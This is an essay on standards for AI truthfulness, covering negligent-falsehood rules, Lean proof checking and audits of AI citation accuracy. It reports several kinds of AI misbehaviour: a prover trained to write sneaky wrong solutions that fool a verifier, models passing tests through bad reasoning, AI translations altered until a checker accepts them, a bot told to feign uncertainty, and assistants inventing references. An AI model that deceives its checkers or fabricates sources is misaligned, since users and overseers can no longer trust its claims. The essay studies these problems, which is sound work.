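Evaluators would first have to work out what a statement means. Mount Everest is the world's tallest mountain but not its largest by volume, so the sentence "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true on one reading and false on the other. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If 80% of listeners would take "biggest" to mean "tallest", and the evaluators score that reading 1 for accuracy and the other 0, the sentence scores 0.8.

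The evaluators then judge how likely each claim is to be false. They may use any evidence, including evidence that came to light after the system made the claim. If they find a claim too likely to be false, they consider whether an AI system could have recognised this with the information available at the time.

One way to judge whether a false statement was negligent is to compare it with what similar systems would say in the same position. Suppose a sales system states that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. If almost every other sales system would describe the same hats more accurately, or admit to not knowing, the statement was negligent. This comparison fails if all hat sellers have the same reason to exaggerate.

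Alternatively, evaluators could train a varied group of benchmark systems to score claims for accuracy. A claim would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark scored it below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.05. The claim is negligent if the benchmark gives it 0.1, but not if the benchmark gives it 0.7, perhaps because only a later laboratory test revealed the problem. This approach would be difficult because evaluators would have to score very different kinds of claim consistently.

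Neither method depends on how capable the particular system is. If either did, a company could escape blame by deploying a weak system, or one that merely seemed weak.

To judge a whole system, evaluators have to combine their verdicts on many claims, and a simple average could treat many small inaccuracies as worse than one outright falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* gives more weight to gross falsehoods. If *a* is 1, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 add up to 1, the same score as one completely false claim. If *a* is 3, the ten claims add up to only 0.01, while the completely false claim still scores 1.

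Such testing would be expensive. To measure the error rate of a system that states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, evaluators would need at least thousands of inputs that resemble what real users type. Evans and colleagues would therefore combine certification before release with rulings on statements that people report afterwards. Cheap software could handle most reports, and expert panels or juries could decide the few that remained in doubt.

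### Dissent with suitable doubt

A consensus can be wrong, and AI systems could not help correct it if evaluators penalised every departure from it. Evans and colleagues would allow a system to make any claim if it expressed enough doubt. The system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

A caveat has to discourage listeners from relying too much on the system and encourage them to look elsewhere. Attaching a probability to a claim is not enough to do this. A system that says it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is expressing great confidence in a number, and evaluators could penalise it for that.

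On disputed questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, a system could keep to facts that are easy to check, such as how economists answered a survey. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question. This approach resembles Wikipedia's practice of attributing conflicting views to the people who hold them. "The newspaper gave the date as 2 May" is true even if the bridge opened on another day, so a cautious system could meet a truth standard by doing much of what a source standard would require.

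One worry is that systems would attach caveats to everything, and people would learn to ignore them as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to build them. They may underestimate the incentive to hedge, since developers would be penalized for false statements but not for excessive caveats. Another worry is that a sufficiently persuasive system could mislead people despite its caveats. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring systems to explain the consensus view whenever they depart from it.

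### Truth, knowledge and reasonable belief

Philosophers have a similar debate about what entitles a person to assert something. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that people should assert only what they know. Suppose your friend has one of the million tickets in a lottery, and the draw has taken place but neither of you has heard the result. If you tell your friend flatly that the ticket lost, you are almost certainly right, but you seem to have claimed more than you were entitled to. Williamson explains this by saying that you didn't know the ticket had lost.

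Matthew Weiner, in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005), defended truth as the norm of assertion. An experienced naval officer who predicts that the enemy will wait until nightfall to attack may not know this, yet the prediction seems proper. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), argued that speakers need not know or believe what they say, as long as it is reasonable for them to believe and they say it partly for that reason. She described a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it.

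By Evans and colleagues' definitions, Lackey's teacher is truthful but not honest, and her pupils are better off than if she had been honest. Like Lackey's norm, a rule against negligent falsehoods excuses a false statement that was reasonable on the evidence. But it is more lenient towards lucky guesses than Lackey's norm or Williamson's. If a chatbot with no evidence picks 9 May at random, it neither knows the date nor has good reason to believe it, yet evaluators who check the date will find nothing to penalise. They would notice the guessing only by testing the chatbot on many dates, whereas a reader who asked for a source would notice it straight away.

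### Who decides what is true

Evans and colleagues accept that "nobody has full knowledge of what's true" and that any body of evaluators will make mistakes. Political interests could capture such a body and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even well-meaning evaluators could entrench the opinions of their time if AI systems kept repeating those opinions to all their users.

Their answer is to restrict the evaluators to egregious untruths and leave reasonable people free to disagree. Evaluators would hear evidence from the company concerned, publish as much of their reasoning as they could, treat many rulings as provisional, and reverse penalties where possible if a claim turned out to be true. The rules would apply only to AI systems, not human speech. These safeguards would reduce the damage from honest mistakes, but they would offer less protection if someone captured the evaluators,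 because the evaluators also decide which untruths are egregious.

Evans and colleagues suggest some institutions to learn from in setting up this body, but they do not settle on a design. Courts let each side argue its case and appeal. Prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, reward accuracy with money. Wikipedia is decentralised, so it can take in new information quickly and draw on many kinds of expertise.

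Wikipedia is an awkward model for this purpose because its editors defer to published sources and avoid ruling on what is true. Evaluators who copied that method would mark 9 May as false until someone published the engineer's evidence, so they would be testing whether a statement matches published sources instead of whether it is true. They would also face the same disputes as Wikipedia's editors over which sources are reliable.

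Wikipedia's essay on verifiability and truth, which gives the views of some contributors, recommends that editors also try to make sure a source is correct. They might look up the source's own sources, search for opposing opinions, and judge the source by its accuracy rather than its pedigree. However, the essay defines truth as conformity with "known and accepted facts". That would not help the engineer, because hardly anyone yet knows or accepts the correct date.

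Wikipedia's essay on verifiable but false material lists several ways an article should be true besides matching its sources. It should be true to the present, so an editor can't rely on an old source to write that the *Titanic* sails weekly between England and the United States. It should also agree with common sense and give a fair impression overall. The essay acknowledges that recognising a falsehood often takes expertise, which is a problem for a site that cannot confirm who its experts are. But AI companies can hire specialists, check their qualifications and have them test a system's answers, so it is more reasonable to expect truth from these companies than from anonymous volunteers.

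### When the evaluators know less than the system

In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. Even AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fitted that assumption because scientists could test any single prediction in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues expected this to change, and in some fields it has.

If evaluators cannot check a system's claim, they can either penalise it, in which case nobody benefits from the system's knowledge, or assume it is true, in which case the system can lie without penalty.

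Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether the simplest approach would work, which is to train a system to give true answers to questions people can check and hope that it also gives true answers to the rest. They also discuss using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, certifying a training method instead of individual statements, and developing something like a lie detector for a model's internal states. They write that having no such method ready when people need it would be "cause for extreme concern".

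All these methods require people to trust something other than the statement itself. Certifying a training method, for example, requires evidence that it produces truthful answers even where nobody can check them, which was the original problem. One of the more modest proposals partly avoids this by having evaluators ask many follow-up questions about related matters that they can check, and requiring the system to change its answer when contrary evidence appears. This could expose a system that told further lies to protect an earlier one, though it would not prove a difficult claim true.

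### Standards now in force

The leading AI companies have adopted standards closer to honesty than to truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues define them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. Under the constitution, Claude should be "truthful", in the sense of sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, and should not tell even white lies. Claude should also express calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, defer to reliable sources over their own reasoning. The constitution's account of honesty includes no general duty to cite sources.

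OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and one of them is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so the requirement mainly concerns the model's account of itself. By default, the model should also approach questions objectively. It may argue for a particular view if a user explicitly asks, but should not adopt one because it expects the user to like it. OpenAI acknowledges that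 its models do not yet fully follow the document.

The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from August 2026, had a main section called "Seek the truth together". The new version no longer has that heading, as a side-by-side comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) shows. This probably matters less than it seems, since Mowshowitz finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

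An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) covers truth, uncertainty and sources in more detail. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model was to rely on evidence from reliable sources, emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and provide citations "when appropriate". If a fact might have changed, such as the population of Paraguay, it was to search the web rather than rely on memory. It was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user did, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences.

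That version also ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is a standard of truth because it ranks even a sincere mistake below giving no answer.

When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it, which the ranking does not specify. Suppose training gives the five outcomes scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would average 0.4 points by stating it confidently and 0.2 by hedging. Whenever it is more than 50% sure, it does best by sounding certain. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead, the model does best by hedging when it is between 50% and about 83% sure. Evans and colleagues similarly want penalties to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood.

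In the 2025 version, the rule against lying was a default that others could override. In one example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks whether the bot runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI explained that the model should follow developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", although developers who misled people might be breaking its usage policies. Under Evans and colleagues' proposal, this reply would be a negligent falsehood, and the developer who ordered it would be responsible.

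OpenAI is also wary of deciding too much itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI can't avoid a similar role on questions of fact, since someone has to decide which answers are right before a model can learn to prefer them.

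The US government has made truth a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order does not require models to cite sources. The second principle, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the example it gives is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to obtain documentation about the models they buy and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

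Agencies have been turning this into purchasing rules. In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, revised a draft contract clause, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued its policy for new contracts at the start of October, before any formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the policy took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That month the Pentagon also sent its acquisition leaders guidance on supporting the truth-seeking and neutrality directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

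The order's wording on truth and uncertainty is close to what Evans and colleagues wanted, and the order covers only what the government buys. But it shows how easily political interests can enter a truth standard. The administration that requires models to be truthful has named one political programme as an example of dogma, and a later administration could name another. The agency that judges whether a model complies is also the customer. If it cancels a contract because the vendor did not comply and did not fix the problem, the order allows it to charge the vendor for removing the system.

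## The case for accepting reasoning that can be checked without a source

Some claims can be checked without a published source or a panel of evaluators. If an AI system states that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. The check doesn't depend on who made the claim, whether anyone has published it, or how often the system is wrong about other things.

People who take the third position would accept any claim that others can check, and they see publication as only one way to make checking possible. A proof, a calculation, a program released with its data, or a repeatable experiment could also let others check a claim. In effect, this position would extend Wikipedia's exception for routine calculations to ones that are far from routine.

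Wikipedia defers to publishers because its editors are anonymous, but that reason does not apply to a multiplication, which is right or wrong whoever did it. The third position also partly solves a problem that worried Evans and colleagues, which is how to judge an AI system that knows more than its evaluators. Finding the factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but multiplying them to check the result takes a moment, so a reader can be sure of an answer that no person could have found.

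Checkable evidence varies in how much it establishes. Rerunning a program on its data can confirm that the reported figures follow from the data, but not that anyone collected the data properly. Repeating an experiment tests the claim against the world, though it takes equipment and time, and the result may differ by chance. A proof leaves the least room for doubt, because its conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. Proofs are therefore the best test of the third position.

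### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, which makes every step explicit. Many mathematicians and AI companies use one called Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. They write the definition: a whole number is even if it is twice some whole number.
2. They write the statement: for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
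3. They, or an AI system, write the proof. Since *a* and *b* are even, there are whole numbers *k* and *m* such that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*. The proof offers *k* + *m* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*, and refers to a law of arithmetic in Lean's library under which 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
4. Lean turns this into a proof term, a fully explicit version that accounts for every step.
5. A small program called the kernel checks the proof term against the rules of Lean's logic. If the proof had offered *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would have rejected it.

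People rarely write every step of a proof themselves. They use tactics, which are programs that look for steps and fill them in. Lean's reference manual says every tactic must produce a proof term for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, this holds however complicated the program that produces the proof is. An AI system can be treated as one more such program, because the kernel checks only the finished proof, even if the system made things up while searching for it.

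Proofs can also have gaps. Lean provisionally accepts the word "sorry" in place of a step. A command that lists every assumption behind a theorem reveals the gap, since a finished proof should depend on at most three standard axioms.

Lean's guide to validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends a stricter procedure for them. A trusted person writes the statement in one file and leaves the proof blank. The AI system supplies the proof in a second file. A tool called comparator then checks that the statements and definitions in the two files match exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it.

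The extra kernels are there because any single kernel may have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explained that the kernel had accepted the proof because it lacked a check. The developers had a fix ready an hour after another researcher reported the bug.

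A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) had presented a third checker, lean4lean, as the first complete alternative to the original kernel for the current version of Lean, able to check the whole of Lean's mathematical library. But lean4lean shared the kernel's bug because its handling of the relevant definitions was ported from the kernel. A second checker adds much less assurance if its makers copied the first.

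According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more proof checkers, and one public collection had 36 by December 2026. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and people used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

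### Whether the statement is the intended one

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to let *a*, *b* and *c* be natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

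People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone means to prove something about a large class of numbers but writes conditions that no number can meet, such as being both below 3 and above 5. The theorem then applies to no numbers at all, but the kernel will still accept a proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements rest on too many definitions for that. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author thought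 the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a slip in defining one of the groups would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem unprovable, but it is much less direct than reading a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A simpler mistake is to assume that a Lean file covers everything in the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proved an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "it comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main theorem."

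The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the kernel has not checked the argument that people will read.

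Bastounis and colleagues also proved that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their result concerns resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. It rules out a program that always translates correctly, but a person can still compare one short statement with its translation.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much of this checking a machine can do. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

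If an AI system claims that some setting of *n* switches satisfies a list of rules, it can give the setting, and a reader can check it against each rule. Finding the setting is much harder, because *n* switches have 2*ⁿ* settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that no method could avoid this exponential growth, because there is some number *c* greater than zero for which every algorithm needs time 2*ᶜⁿ*. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

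On 26 October OpenAI released a paper in which one of its models refuted the hypothesis, along with a Lean proof. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's result two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes time

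2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Refuting the hypothesis requires an exponent that falls below *cn* for large enough *n*, however small *c* is. Both versions meet this requirement, although the numbers involved are enormous. The table ignores constant factors and uses logarithms to base 2.

| Number of switches, *n* | Exponent in the paper | Exponent in the Lean proof |
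|---|---|---|
| 2^65,536 | *n*/16 | *n* |
| 2^(2^32) | *n*/2,048 | *n*/64 |

Nobody could confirm the result by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated from the paper, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the faster version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, which is more than any computer could store. An experiment would find no improvement, so the claim rests entirely on the proof.

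People still had to compare the Lean statement with the claim. Szeider read OpenAI's statement and judged that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the slower time. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, according to Novaknown, and kept the file containing the statement short so that a reader could do the same. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what such a reader has to check, including whether 3-SAT and running time are defined in the usual way.

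The definition of running time needed more work. Both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, pointed out that the argument connecting the two was informal. In November he reported further checks that closed this gap, though Claude agents had written them and a few steps were still in prose. Novaknown quotes him as saying that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook's "remains a reading, not a theorem".

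Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version of the paper "completely unreadable", as 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and a team rewrote it before release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by the time Fortnow wrote his account. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof, but thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

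Under the third standard, an AI system could have told its users on 26 October that the hypothesis was false and pointed them to the Lean proof. It would not have had to wait for a journal, and nobody would have had to trust OpenAI's model.

### Proofs that few people can check

Most users could not have checked that proof themselves, and some proofs are beyond most specialists. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Xena describes an attempt to check it on a personal computer, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

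Anyone without such a machine has to take someone else's word that the check succeeded. This is still better than taking the AI system's word, because the report is only about whether a certain program accepted a certain file, and anyone who doubts it and has enough equipment can repeat the test. Wikipedia's rule similarly allows a source that exists only in a distant museum.

Mathematicians relied on one another in this way long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known results in his field and trusted their authors and other readers. Such trust can be misplaced. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired.

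Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, and he couldn't explain it. A Lean proof can likewise leave all its readers certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. That is enough for a standard of accuracy but disappointing to a mathematician.

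### Training models to write checkable solutions

AI developers could also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that rewarding a model only for reaching the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow.

They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, which wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, which judged them. In its helpful role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the latest sneaky ones.

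As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People judging solutions in limited time also became better at recognising that the helpful solutions were correct, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. The gain in clarity reduced accuracy, as a model trained purely for correct answers solved more of the problems.

People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training continued, so practice at convincing a checker can also make wrong arguments more persuasive. The researchers could keep the two roles apart because they knew the right answers in advance. If nobody knew the answer, a reader would have only the argument to go by, and either role might have produced a clear, convincing one. Lean's kernel is a better check in this respect because a persuasive style has no effect on it.

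This kind of training differs from reinforcement learning on "verifiable" tasks, a common way of improving AI models, where "verifiable" means that a program can score the answer automatically, for instance by comparing it with a stored solution or running tests on computer code. The person who later uses the model doesn't have the developer's stored solution. A model can also get a full score by reaching the right number through bad reasoning, or by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Such training may therefore make a model more accurate without giving its users anything to check. Formal proofs are verifiable in both senses, because the kernel that scores a proof during training can check it again for a reader.

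### Claims that rest on records

No calculation can show when the footbridge opened. Anyone can work out that 9 May 1962 was a Wednesday, but 2 May was also a Wednesday. To choose between the two dates, a reader needs evidence from someone who was there. The engineer's dated photograph is such evidence, but the reader still has to trust that nobody added the date later.

Most historical claims and many legal ones can't be checked by reasoning alone. An AI system can set out its calculation of a tax bill for a reader to follow line by line, but the reader needs the statute to confirm the tax rate, because a legislature set it. Readers also need records to confirm that a person signed a contract or that a court overturned a judgment.

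A reader who has the data from a drug trial can recompute the results and catch a mistake in the statistics, but can't tell from the data whether the patients took the pills or whether the researchers quietly dropped those who did badly. Repeating the trial would provide new evidence, but it could take years and need hundreds of patients, and someone who has to decide about a prescription this week can't wait.

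Many useful answers combine claims that need a source with reasoning that can be checked without one. If a parent asks an AI system how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 18 kilograms, the system needs a source for the dose per kilogram but not for the multiplication, as long as it shows it.

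## Whether AI citations support the claims they accompany

A citation for the dose per kilogram helps the parent only if the cited page gives that dose. Since 2023, researchers have been comparing the claims AI systems make with the pages cited for them. Most of the pages exist and concern the right subject, but in most of these audits, between a quarter and two-thirds of the claims lacked full support. The share varied widely with the system, the questions and the judge.

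### Search engines and early deep research agents

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that answered in their own words: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each one 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. 34 people judged the responses. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision).

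The answers people found most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages. A copied sentence usually matches its source but may not answer the question.

By 2025, companies were selling deep research agents as well as search engines. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems of both kinds. Of these, 168 concerned debates, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the other 135. An AI judge compared the statements in each answer with the sources the system had listed, making about 80,000 comparisons.

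Among the deep research agents, the share of citations that supported their statement ranged from 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 50% for Google's Gemini. The Gemini figure is from the paper's table, but the paper's text gives it as 40%. For GPT-5 with ordinary web search, the share was 31%. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

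The finding that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support is hard to believe. According to the same table, its answers averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, or three or four accurate citations per answer. But if the 97.5% figure is right, only about one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to introductions and other asides.

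The judge was GPT-5 itself. On 100 comparisons that people also made, its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If half of those statements had support and the judge erred equally in both directions, that correlation means it agreed with people about 81% of the time. It would then score a system with flawless citations at about 81%, close to what GPT-5's deep research mode received. The best systems may therefore have been better than their scores.

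### News answers that journalists checked

The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the study, 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

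In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave readers no link to a specific page they could check. Other answers cited pages that did not contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave detailed figures, many of which appeared in neither of its sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only create an impression of research.

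One answer treated the absence of information in a source as evidence that something had not happened. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the website, he had not.

The percentages count whole answers, and a single bad citation may make an answer count as faulty even if its other citations are fine, so they can't be compared with scores that count sentences. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to write phrases like "according to CBC News" without citing any CBC page. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims of this sort in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they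 want regulators to act and assistants to link to them more prominently, but they are also well placed to know what they published.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest thing to a successor is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Staff found that many of the answers were accurate, but that the chatbots were inconsistent in citing sources for their claims.

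### More correct answers, fewer supported ones

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, on more than 4,000 hard factual questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Between the two tests, the accuracy of the overviews and the support from their cited pages moved in opposite directions. One AI judge decided whether each overview was correct, and another, built by Oumi, decided whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

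The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports results that Oumi produced for the *New York Times*. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% of the time with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. As a share of all answers, these correct but not fully supported ones rose from about 31% to 51%.

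| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

The newer version is better by the standard of truth but worse by the standard of verifiability. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". One possible weakness is that a longer overview has more chances to include an unsupported sentence, so the decline may partly reflect a change in length. Even so, an audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the decline.

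### References that do not exist

The crudest failure is citing a page that never existed. Several assistants in the EBU study made up plausible links to broadcasters' websites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted stories on sensitive subjects.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how often these systems invent the links they cite. A program requests each link and, if it fails, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers count a failed link as dead if the archive has a copy and as invented if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so some dead links to real pages will be counted as invented. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, but this error would make them too high.

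Across ten systems, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% appeared to be invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%. Most of the OpenAI agent's broken links had once worked, which suggests it found real pages through an outdated index. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, every failed link appeared to be invented.

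In a second test, three newer models produced 168,021 links in response to 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the links failed, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the failure rate in healthcare and medicine was 17.4%.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed failures fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the tool could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had just flagged.

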